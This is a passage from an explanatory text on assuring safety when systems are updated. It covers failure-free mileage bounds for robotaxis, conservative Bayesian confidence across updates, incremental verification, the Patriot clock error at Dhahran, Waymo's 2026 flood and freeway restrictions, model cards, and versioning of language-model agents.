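*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this bound to American roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that an autonomous car is at least as safe, a company would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would take about 137 weeks.

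Releases don't stay in service that long. The Waymo release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks before the hotfix replaced it everywhere. At two million miles a week, nine weeks without a death would support only the claim that the death rate is below 17 per 100 million miles, which is about 15 times the human rate.

The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. To have an 80% chance, it would have to be about 13 times safer. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

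Less serious events are more frequent, so their rates take less time to assess. The table uses Kalra and Paddock's formulas and their rates for human drivers, and its times assume two million miles of driving a week. The last column shows the distance needed to measure a rate to within 20%, which requires about 96 events.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Distance without any event | Distance to measure the rate to within 20% |
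| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million miles (137 weeks) | 8.8 billion miles (85 years) |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million miles (2 weeks) | 125 million miles (62 weeks) |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million miles (under a week) | 51 million miles (25 weeks) |

Real fleets have crashes and injuries, so the last column is more realistic for those two rows. Even the crash rate takes about half a year to measure.

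Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades earlier. Aviation rules require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be at most one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that with the zero-failure bound would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't establish reliability at this level. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, don't remove the need for excessive testing.

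Littlewood and Strigini made a similar case in the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that a system can be worse than required and still good enough to pass any test that is practical to run. Western aviation regulators responded by accepting evidence that developers followed demanding practices, instead of asking for statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults. Robotaxi companies can't rely on such evidence as much, because many established ways of checking conventional software don't work on trained models.

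### Does every update reset the count?

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts a record of past use only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. Under that rule, a record built up on one version no longer counts once the system is updated.

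The argument for the rule has three premises: the recorded miles are evidence about the old version, the new version may behave differently in any situation, and nobody knows a limit on how much worse it could be. Its conclusion is that the old miles support no claim about the new version.

The premise about the recorded miles is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. Applied strictly, it would undermine most of the records people now cite. The 50 million driverless miles in the IIHS study almost certainly came from many releases, so they don't measure the crash rate of any one release. Most people still think those miles are evidence about Waymo's current cars, and they are probably right. Salako and colleagues argue that evidence from a slightly different version is still relevant, but somewhat less so, and that the hard part is working out how much less.

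Whether a new version could behave differently in any situation depends on the update. If the robot's battery code is strictly isolated from the rest of its software, correcting it can't change how the robot recognises people. A retrained model could differ anywhere, since retraining can produce new errors on cases that the old model got right. But that doesn't mean it is likely to be worse overall. Salako and colleagues say that small changes rarely reduce reliability radically. They give no count to support this, and experience with conventional software may not apply to retrained networks.

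The argument depends mostly on there being no known limit to how much worse the new version could be. One way to find a limit is to measure the difference between the versions. Suppose a company replays m miles of recorded driving and finds no situation in which the new version causes a fatal crash that the old one avoided. The zero-failure bound then applies to the new failures, so their rate is below 3/m. But showing that an update adds less than 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles would take three billion miles of replay, all realistic enough to trust. A sample can't establish the limit for such rare events, so the company needs an argument about the change itself.

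The reset argument is therefore right that a company can't just add the old miles to the new version's total. The mistake is to treat a difference of unknown size as if nothing were known about it. Under a reset rule, a company that added an independent emergency brake would lose its whole record, as would one that replaced the entire driving model. The rule would also discourage repairs, because a company with 200 million clean miles could keep them only by leaving a known fault in place.

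Other regulators accept comparisons with an older system. In the United States, a new medical device can qualify for simplified approval if its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as it was before the change. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) give both examples in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, where they set out to calculate how much evidence such a comparison provides.

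### Adding up the doubts

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. If they choose one because it makes the mathematics easy, the result may be more optimistic than their evidence warrants. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements that they can defend, and uses the worst result from all the priors that fit those statements.

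Suppose an assessor assigns probability 0.95 to the old version meeting its safety target and 0.90 to the new version being no worse than the old one. The new version can miss the target only if at least one of these beliefs is false. The first is false with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.10, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.15, which it reaches if they are never both false. The new version therefore meets the target with probability at least 0.85.

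In general, if the assessor's doubt about the old version is α and the confidence that the new one is no worse is c, the bound is c − α, or zero if that is negative. A second update of the same kind adds another 0.10 of doubt and lowers the bound to 0.75. The table shows the bound after further updates and compares it with the result if the doubts are independent and the probabilities therefore multiply.

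| Updates since the old version | Worst case | If the doubts are independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

After ten updates the worst-case bound is zero. To keep it at 0.90 through 20 updates, the assessor would need 99.75% confidence in each one.

The starting figure of 0.95 also needs justification. A clean record of 275 million miles gives 95% statistical confidence that the car is safe enough. This matches a probability of 0.95 if the assessor considered all failure rates equally likely beforehand, but most assessors would have had some other view, so their probability may differ.

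#### What a longer record for the old version adds

Salako and colleagues found that more failure-free miles with the old version don't always raise confidence in the new one. In one set of examples, the assessor was 95% confident that the new version was no worse than the old one. Worst-case confidence in the new version rose until the old one had completed roughly 500 million runs without failure, then began to fall.

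The reason is that the assessor never specified when the other 5% applies. The new version might be worse in exactly the cases where the old one is superb, because a superb system is hard to match. As the clean record grows, it becomes most likely that the old version is superb, and the worst-case calculation then assumes that the new version is worse.

A stronger belief removes this effect. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, assume "unconditional improvement", meaning that the new version is no worse than the old with probability φ, however good the old one really is. Each clean mile with the old version then adds confidence in the new one, but that confidence can only approach φ. If φ is 0.90, even a billion clean miles before the update can't give more than 90% confidence after it. To gain more confidence,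 the company needs either a better argument about the change or miles with the new version.

The opposite mistake is to transfer too much evidence. Littlewood and colleagues show that reusing the old version's probabilities as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. In one of their examples, after 10,000 successful tests of the new version, this method gives an expected 0.8 failures per 10,000 demands, while the worst case is 1.4. The method is optimistic because an improved version of a bad system may still be bad, but just good enough to pass the tests.

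### How miles with the new version help

Small doubts can dominate a risk estimate. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system supposedly proved to have a failure probability of one in ten million. If there is a 10% chance that the proof is wrong and the true figure is one in a hundred, the overall failure probability is about one in a thousand, which is ten thousand times the claimed figure.

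This kind of risk falls quickly with successful operation, because a very bad system soon fails. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% confident that an old system fails on at most one demand in a thousand, and 90% confident that its replacement is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case probability that the replacement fails on its next demand is 11%, since it might fail every time. This drops to 0.5% after ten successful tests and to just over 0.1% after a thousand. Further tests barely help, because the assessor made no claim that the old system might fail less often than once per thousand demands, and so the worst case never assumes that either system does.

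For road deaths, similar reasoning gives a much shorter distance than 275 million miles. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and assume the worst case for the other 10%, that the car is just slightly too dangerous. The odds that the car is safe enough are then 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the evidence has to multiply them by 2.11. Driving n miles without a death multiplies them by about e^(pn), where p is the human death rate per mile. Solving for n gives about 69 million miles, the figure Bishop and colleagues quote.

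Under unconditional improvement, a company can get this head start from the old version's record if that record is long enough to leave little doubt that the old version was far safer than the target. With φ at 0.90, the new version needs 69 million clean miles to reach 95% confidence, which still takes about 35 weeks at two million miles a week.

In a simplified calculation, each release covers 18 million miles without a death before another update replaces it. Each update has a 10% chance of making a safe version unsafe and never makes an unsafe one safe. The miles slightly raise confidence that the current version is safe, but the next update lowers it by more. Over many releases, confidence just after each update falls to about 44%. If the chance of a harmful update is 1%, confidence settles at about 94%. A company that releases often can therefore keep the benefit of its record only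 if it has very good reasons to trust each change. Making changes less often or driving more miles between them would also help.

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful for cars. If a release handles one construction zone badly, a hundred cars may make the same mistake there on the same day. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative bounds that account for an assessor's doubts about independence.

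### What could justify 0.90?

Littlewood and colleagues say they know of no real case in which anyone has quantified their confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one, and the values they use themselves are illustrative. The best grounds for high confidence are arguments about how the change works, and Salako and colleagues describe several.

The case for carrying over test evidence is strongest when engineers leave the old system unchanged and add an independent safeguard. If the safeguard can only prevent failures, the new version will fail only in situations where the old one also failed, however good or bad the old one was. Some doubt remains because the safeguard can have design faults. The delivery robot's rule for stopping at tall obstacles is close to this pattern, but it could introduce a new failure if it made the robot stop in the road for a cardboard box.

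Removing a known fault gives weaker grounds for carrying evidence over to the new version. The repair should make the system safer whatever the old version's failure rate, but some repairs introduce new faults. Confidence that a repair has helped depends on how often similar repairs have made similar systems worse. Without such a record, Littlewood and colleagues suggest a cautious confidence of 0.5, reasoning that repairs help more often than they harm. If confidence in the old version were 0.95, the lower bound on confidence in the new one would be only 0.45.

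A supplier can also replace a system with one built by better methods. This gives reason to expect that most systems built with the better methods are more reliable than most built with the weaker ones. But a particular old system may have been unusually good and its replacement unusually poor, so the replacement isn't certain to be more reliable, and a long clean record for the old version can weaken the case for the new one.

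A supplier could in principle use its past updates to estimate the chance that a new one does no harm. The zero-failure bound applies to updates as well as miles, so to support a 90% chance at 95% confidence, the supplier needs 29 comparable updates in a row that did no harm. However, it would have to know that none of them raised the rate of serious accidents, and the nine weeks each release spends on the road are far too short to show that. In practice, the supplier would have to judge past updates by less serious events and simulations.

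Retraining is the hardest update to justify. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to remove faults from machine-learning systems may make the failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement. Companies also make many updates for reasons other than removing faults, such as a smoother ride, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that better performance does not imply better safety. For such a change, a figure of 0.90 would need its own evidence. This is another reason to prefer a narrow fix when one is available, since the supplier can keep more of the old record as well as more of its test results.

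The same mathematics applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, where the assessor needs confidence that the new city is no harder to drive in than the old one. The engineers who reused Ariane 4's navigation software on Ariane 5 wrongly made a similar assumption.

### Claims that only have to last until the next release

A company that plans to replace a release in nine weeks may only need to show that the release will probably get through those weeks without a serious accident. It may not need to know the release's lifetime accident rate. Bishop and colleagues work out how much past operation supports the more limited claim.

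Suppose an assessor believes, before operation starts, that the system has no dangerous faults at all with probability P. If it does have faults, let x be the probability that it would have survived its operation so far. Given a clean record, the probability that it will also survive an equally long period in the future is

(P + (1 − P) · x²) / (P + (1 − P) · x)

The assessor doesn't know x, so the conservative approach is to use the value that gives the lowest result. With P = 0.82, that value is about 0.48, meaning the faults had about an even chance of staying hidden, and the result is 0.95. The result would be higher if x were close to zero, because the clean record would have ruled the faults out, or close to one, because they would hardly matter.

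With 82% prior confidence, nine clean weeks justify 95% confidence in the next nine, if the fleet drives the same distance each week. With about 92% prior confidence, they justify 95% confidence in the next 45 weeks, or five times the past mileage. A growing fleet covers that distance sooner. If it has added cars at a steady rate since it started, it will drive five times its past mileage in only about 1.45 times as long as it has already been operating. A company could use these figures to decide how quickly to add cars.

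The method suits simple machines best. Bishop and colleagues think a high probability of having no dangerous faults is plausible for a heavy truck in a mine or a crane in a factory, especially with a simple, well-tested safety monitor. They don't expect it for a car in ordinary traffic, but the method still works there as an approximation during early trials, when the fleet has driven so little that a very low failure rate is almost the same as zero. A single accident removes all the confidence gained from the fleet's driving.

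*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this work with more worst-case formulas for the probability of operating without failure in the future.

Bishop and colleagues' calculation assumes that the failure probability stays the same throughout, so it can't simply continue after an update. If the company can show that the change doesn't reduce safety, it can count the old version's operation as if it belonged to the new one. If it is only 90% sure, it needs a method that combines its doubt about the change with its doubt about the failure probability, which Bishop and colleagues left for later research.

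### Reusing a proof after a small change

For some properties, engineers can calculate a limit on the difference between two versions instead of estimating one. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a defined set. For example, the set could contain one recorded image of a pedestrian and every image that differs from it by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel, which is too many images to test. The verifier would try to prove that the detector reports a person in all of them.

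Verifying a network can take a lot of computing time, and the existing proof doesn't cover the network after it is retrained. Incremental verification is meant to reuse part of that proof. The simplest approach uses the margin by which the old network passed.

Suppose the robot's detector reports a person whenever a score is above zero, and the verifier has proved that the score is at least 0.8 for every image in the set. In its last step, the detector multiplies the outputs of ten internal units by ten weights and adds the results. The old proof also shows that each of these outputs stays between -5 and 5. If an update changes only the ten weights, each by at most 0.01, the score can change by at most 10 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.5. The score is therefore still at least 0.3, so the proof carries over without running the verifier again.

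If the weights change by up to 0.02, the score could fall by 1.0, which is more than the margin. The detector may still report a person in every image, but the verifier has to run again to prove that it does. Retraining usually changes weights throughout the network, and a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones, so even small weight changes can lower the score by more than the margin.

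When the margin is too small, a verifier can reuse the way it divided up the problem for the old network. Many networks contain units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. If the verifier can't prove the property directly, it picks one of these units, treats the negative and positive cases separately, and keeps dividing until it can prove each case. For the new network, it starts from the old network's final list of cases, checks each one with the new weights, and divides further only where a check fails. This saves time searching for useful divisions and still gives a complete proof about the new network. It saves the most time when the two networks are nearly the same.

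The number of cases to check limits both the first proof and any repeat of it for a new version. Each unit that the proof splits into cases can double that number, so splitting 30 units can produce more than a billion cases, and a large vision model has millions of units. Complete proofs are therefore most practical for small networks and narrow sets of inputs.

Littlewood and colleagues list formal analysis as one possible reason to believe that a new version is no worse than the old one. If the analysis covered everything the software could do and showed that the new version fails less often, an assessor might claim complete confidence. In practice, the assessor should claim less, because verification tools and the specifications they check can contain mistakes.

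A person detector is especially hard to specify. Engineers can define the set of images close to one recording, but nobody has a mathematical definition of every image that shows a person. A proof that covers 10,000 recordings of upright pedestrians, and the images close to them, could carry over fully from release 3.2 to 3.3 and still not apply to a person who is crouching.

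## Known limitations and restrictions on operation

Warning the operator about crouching people and keeping the delivery robots away from playgrounds reduce the harm while the supplier works on a fix.

### Limitations, defects and accepted risks

A known limitation is a documented condition in which nobody should expect the system to behave acceptably. For example, the supplier may know that the delivery robot's cameras can't see 6 m ahead in thick fog. It then warns the operator and makes no claim about fog in the safety case.

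A defect is a failure in conditions where the supplier claims the system works, such as missing a crouching person on a dry pavement at noon. Before the engineer noticed this fault, it was an undiscovered hazard that nobody could have documented. The safety case also allows one late or missed detection in every 1,000 encounters, which is an accepted residual risk. Nobody can predict which encounter it will be, so the operator can only decide whether to run the service.

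Suppliers have a reason to blur these categories, because adding a line to the manual costs much less than fixing a defect. A useful test is whether the operator can avoid the condition. An operator can keep robots indoors in fog, but it can't keep them away from everyone who might bend down to tie a shoelace, so a general warning about crouching pedestrians would leave the defect unaddressed. The operator could at least act on a warning about particular streets where people often crouch.

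### What a useful entry contains

For release 3.2 of the robot, an entry about crouching people could look like this.

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Condition | A person whose head is less than 1 m above the ground is in the robot's path |
| Consequence | The robot may not brake, and may hit the person at up to 6 km/h while weighing up to 60 kg |
| How to recognise it | The robot gives no warning. Expect the condition around the playground, the primary school and the Saturday market |
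| What the operator must do | Install the map that leaves out those streets, and check every morning that each robot is using it |
| Expiry | When a new release passes the tests with crouching people. If none has passed by 30 June, the robots stop until the supplier has reviewed the entry |

The condition needs a number or a place that the operator can check. Wording such as "people low to the ground" would leave each employee to decide what counts as low. Explaining how to recognize the condition is often the hardest part to write, because a system that fails to detect something usually also fails to report the failure. The operator therefore needs a sign that doesn't depend on the robot, such as a street name or a day of the week.

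Suppliers can easily forget to give a warning an expiry date. The warning that the detector misses crouching people describes release 3.2, and a retrained detector may recognise them or may start missing people on low benches as well. Without an expiry date, the warning could stay in the manual for years after it stopped being true, and operators who find several outdated warnings will probably take the rest less seriously.

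### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery guarding the air base there, which could intercept targets under manual or automated control, never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, traced the failure to a software fault.

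Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected a battery to move often and to run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the Army put the batteries in permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about five times the speed of sound.

#### How the error grew

After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and ignored everything outside a window around that point. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second from startup.

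To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as 1/3 does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the rest and lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second counted. An hour contains 36,000 tenths, so the error grew by 0.0034 seconds an hour. After 100 hours it was 0.3433 seconds. A Scud travels 687 m in that time at about 2,000 m per second, the speed implied by GAO's figures.

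The first three columns of the table come from GAO. The last follows from the auditors' statement that eight hours of running shifted the window by 20%.

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift as a share of the window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
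| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The Patriot could no longer track a Scud at a shift of 50% or more. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its shift was about five times that limit.

#### What the Army knew and what it told the crews

The Army learned about the shift from Israeli data. Patriots had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to use portable ones because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office, the Army team in Alabama that maintained the software. The office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February.

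On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the window and that a software change was coming, but it did not define "very long". Officials told GAO that they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. That was a poor reason to leave out the number, because anyone who did run a battery that long would need it.

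The office could have calculated the 20-hour figure from the data it already had, because a window that shifts by 20% in eight hours will shift by 50% in 20 hours if the shift grows in proportion to time. The warning also understated the consequence. Crews were told that the target would be "offset", when the Patriot would fail to track it.

The warning's most important omission was what crews should do. GAO's account of the warning mentions no instruction to restart the Patriot. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A crew that restarted its battery every eight hours would have done so 12 times in 100 hours, with at most 18 minutes out of action in total, and the shift would never have exceeded 55 m.

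The warning to Patriot crews could have read, "Restart the system at least every eight hours until you have installed the new software." That gives the condition, the action and the expiry, and crews could have timed the eight hours with a watch. The battery at Dhahran must have been running since about the day of the warning, so its crew would have had roughly four days to follow the instruction. A restart wouldn't have guaranteed a hit, but the Patriot's radar would have been searching in the right place.

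The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Delivery took ten days because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Installing it also meant shutting a battery down for one to two hours. Robotaxi companies can update a whole fleet over the air, but they still need weeks to write and test a fix, and the fleet needs a workable instruction until then.

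### Restriction as maintenance

When the operator is also the supplier, it can build the instruction into the system. A restriction removes certain places, times or tasks from the operational design domain. The supplier can narrow the claim in the safety case without changing the software that drives the system. The delivery robot's top claim, which covers the pavements of one named district, would then exclude the streets around the playground, the school and the market.

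Because the detector and the brakes haven't changed, their test results still apply, but the supplier needs new evidence that the robots stay out of the excluded places whenever the exclusion is in force. This is simple to test for a street on a map. If the exclusion depends on fog or floodwater, a person or a system has to detect it in time. Waymo tried both types of restriction in 2026.

#### Flooded roads

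On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars could slow down for such water but not stop.

Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day. It tightened the weather-related controls on where and when they may drive, and changed their maps to keep them out of conditions with a higher risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed its report in early May. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the remedy.

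The restriction failed a month after Waymo introduced it. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and flooding stranded several Waymo cars. According to Claims Journal, Waymo used National Weather Service alerts to plan for floods, but a car reached a flooded road before the service issued any. Waymo told AJC that the alerts were only one of its inputs, but did not answer when asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026).

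The restriction may also have been too narrow. Waymo had written it for faster roads, but one passenger told AJC that her car got stuck while trying to pull over into a flooded church parking lot.

The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* describes the failed measure as a software patch from less than two weeks earlier, but Waymo's filing describes weather controls and map changes from 20 April. The Atlanta floods are therefore evidence against those restrictions. They can't show whether a software repair would have worked, because Waymo hadn't finished one and was still working on further updates in late May.

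Waymo then resorted to a much broader restriction and suspended service in five cities. The pause in Atlanta lasted a week, although only one car there had needed recovery, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called a pause "the responsible and right thing to do" in the short term. But he argued in Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather, because everyone else does.

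#### Freeway construction zones

Six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

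In the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June and covering 3,871 vehicles, the company gave two causes. Some cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, and some had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The improvement that followed the Phoenix incidents, information about planned closures, would not by itself correct the second problem.

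Waymo's first filing with NHTSA listed the remedy as still to come. On 2 July Waymo amended the filing to report that it had installed new software between 16 and 29 June. The software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but Bay Area freeways took longer. According to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, the cars were days away from returning there in late July, more than ten weeks after the second restriction began.

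The repair didn't end the incidents. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Nobody was hurt and no car crashed. The next day, another car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which it said came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

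Waymo announced another recall on 20 November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, and the company still had no final fix at the end of the month.

As with the school-bus fix, the 11 incidents show that the June remedy was incomplete, but without an incident rate per closed lane, they don't show whether it had any effect.

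### Choosing between restriction and repair

Restricting operation is much faster than deploying a software repair. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood and on the day after the Bay Area incidents, while the construction-zone software took four to six weeks to reach the fleet. In the school-bus recall, Waymo installed the repair before filing, but its cars kept driving near school buses for the eight weeks the repair took.

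How well a restriction works depends on whether the system can tell when it applies. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because freeways are on the map, and no car can enter a freeway construction zone while the ban holds. Running time, the condition that mattered at Dhahran, is just as easy to check. Flash floods are harder because they aren't on any map. In San Antonio the car detected the water but made the wrong decision, so a repair could use information the car already had, whereas the restriction relied on predicting where the water would be.

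Precise restrictions interrupt service less but usually need better detection. Suppose a city has 20 serious floods and 60 flood alerts a year, and 16 of the alerts come before a flood. A company that stops its cars for three hours at every alert loses 180 hours of service a year, 132 of them to false alarms, and its cars are still on the road for the four floods that come without an alert. Stopping whenever it rains would avoid those four floods too, but if the city has 600 hours of rain a year, the company would lose more than three times as much service.

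Lost service also gives a company a reason to lift a restriction early. Waymo ended its April freeway restriction once its planned changes were in place, and the May incidents followed within weeks. A better condition for lifting a restriction is evidence that the fault is gone, such as the cars correctly handling a set number of closed lanes with a safety driver on board. California's order comes closer to this, since it stays in force until Waymo demonstrates to the department that its corrections are effective. When a restriction causes little loss of service, as with the robot's rule for stopping at tall obstacles, the company may never make the repair.

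Restrictions can also interfere with each other. In late May 2026, Waymo had suspended freeway rides while it was also restricting or pausing service because of floods. Cars that can't use the freeway have to take other roads, including some 40 mph roads like the one that flooded in San Antonio. Ten restrictions that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations. Nobody will test them all, so each new restriction makes it a little harder to know where the cars can safely go.

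For a dangerous fault, it makes sense to restrict operation first and choose a boundary that is easy to detect, even if it excludes more than necessary. The supplier can narrow the restriction as evidence comes in. Waymo did roughly the reverse with floods, starting with a narrow restriction and widening it after more cars got stuck.

### Model cards and system cards

A company that publishes a trained model often can't restrict how others use it, so it relies on documentation. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard format called a model card, a short document that gives a model's version and date, intended and unsuitable uses, test results for different groups of people, and caveats. A system card covers a whole product in a similar way, including the filters and other software around the model.

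A card can record the condition and consequence of a limitation quite well, but the proposed format has no heading for how a user would recognise the failure as it happens, or for when a warning expires. A card that warns of "reduced accuracy in poor lighting" also doesn't specify how poor the lighting must be, just as the Army's warning about "very long run times" didn't specify how long.

Many developers leave limitations out of their model cards. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often, and the section on training most consistently.

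There is less evidence about whether anyone reads model cards. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. This suggests that some users notice whether a card exists, but it doesn't show that they read the limitations or changed how they used the model. A count of completed sections also can't show whether developers update a card when they learn something new, which matters most if the card is to serve as a maintenance record.

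Recall reports are a useful comparison because a regulator can demand corrections, as NHTSA did with the flood report. The form also has a field for any warning that can occur before the failure, similar to the "how to recognise it" part of a good entry. Waymo left that field blank in both the flood and the construction-zone reports.

Even an amended report goes out of date. Someone who read only the July version of the construction-zone report would conclude that Waymo had fixed its freeway problem, and would learn only from the November recall that the cars were entering closed lanes again. Separate reports or cards, each accurate when written, don't provide a current list of what the system can't do.

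The robot's supplier could keep the list of known limitations current by attaching a test to every entry. For the entry on crouching people, the test would be a set of recordings that release 3.2 fails. The supplier would run it on each new release and close the entry only when a release passes and no other evidence of the fault remains. If a release fails a test that the previous release passed, the supplier would open a new entry before any robot receives the software. The operator would still have to read the list, but the supplier can verify the most important part by checking which map each robot is using.

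## Agents built on language models that change

The delivery robot's supplier knows when the detector has changed because it makes every release itself, but a company that builds an agent on another company's language model may not know when that model has changed. Suppose the robots' operator also uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the robot's log and pays refunds of up to $20 without human approval. It uses a large AI company's model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The operator tested the agent in March. By June the agent may behave differently because the AI company has changed the model, even though the operator has changed nothing.

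### What counts as a version

A language model on its own only produces output such as text. To act, it needs a surrounding program called a scaffold. The scaffold sends the model instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results, repeating these steps until the task ends. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on several parts, and each can change separately.

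| Part | In the refund agent | Who usually changes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and its settings | The trained network that chooses each step, and how long it reasons first | The AI company, though the operator chooses some settings |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as never to promise a delivery time | The operator, or the AI company in a ready-made agent |
| Tools | The log search and the payment function | The operator, or the AI company for built-in tools |
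| Retrieved data | The refund policy and the robots' logs | The operator's staff, often daily |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier conversations with a customer | The agent |
| Permissions | The $20 limit | The operator |

A release of this agent is one approved combination of these parts and the scaffold. Raising the refund limit to $200 might not change what the model writes, but it would make the worst mistake ten times as expensive, so the old tests would no longer support the same claim.

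Retrieved data and memory fit this definition badly, because they can change with every conversation and nobody can approve each state. A stored note that a certain customer always deserves a refund can steer the agent as strongly as a line in the system prompt, which is a reason not to count such data as part of the environment. As a workable compromise, the operator can approve rules for who may edit the policy, what the agent may store and for how long, then test the agent with a sample of realistic notes and some misleading ones.

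Tools can change quickly. In September 2026 Google released a new version of Antigravity, a ready-made agent that writes code and edits files. The old version rewrote the whole file to change it, while the new one replaces a range of lines, so it can make different mistakes. Google scheduled the old version to shut down 18 days after the release. In November it gave the agent a new default model, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Since 3 December, developers have been able to change some Gemini models' instructions and tools mid-conversation, so an agent can change version partway through a task.

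#### Three changes around an unchanged model

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes to the product around the models.

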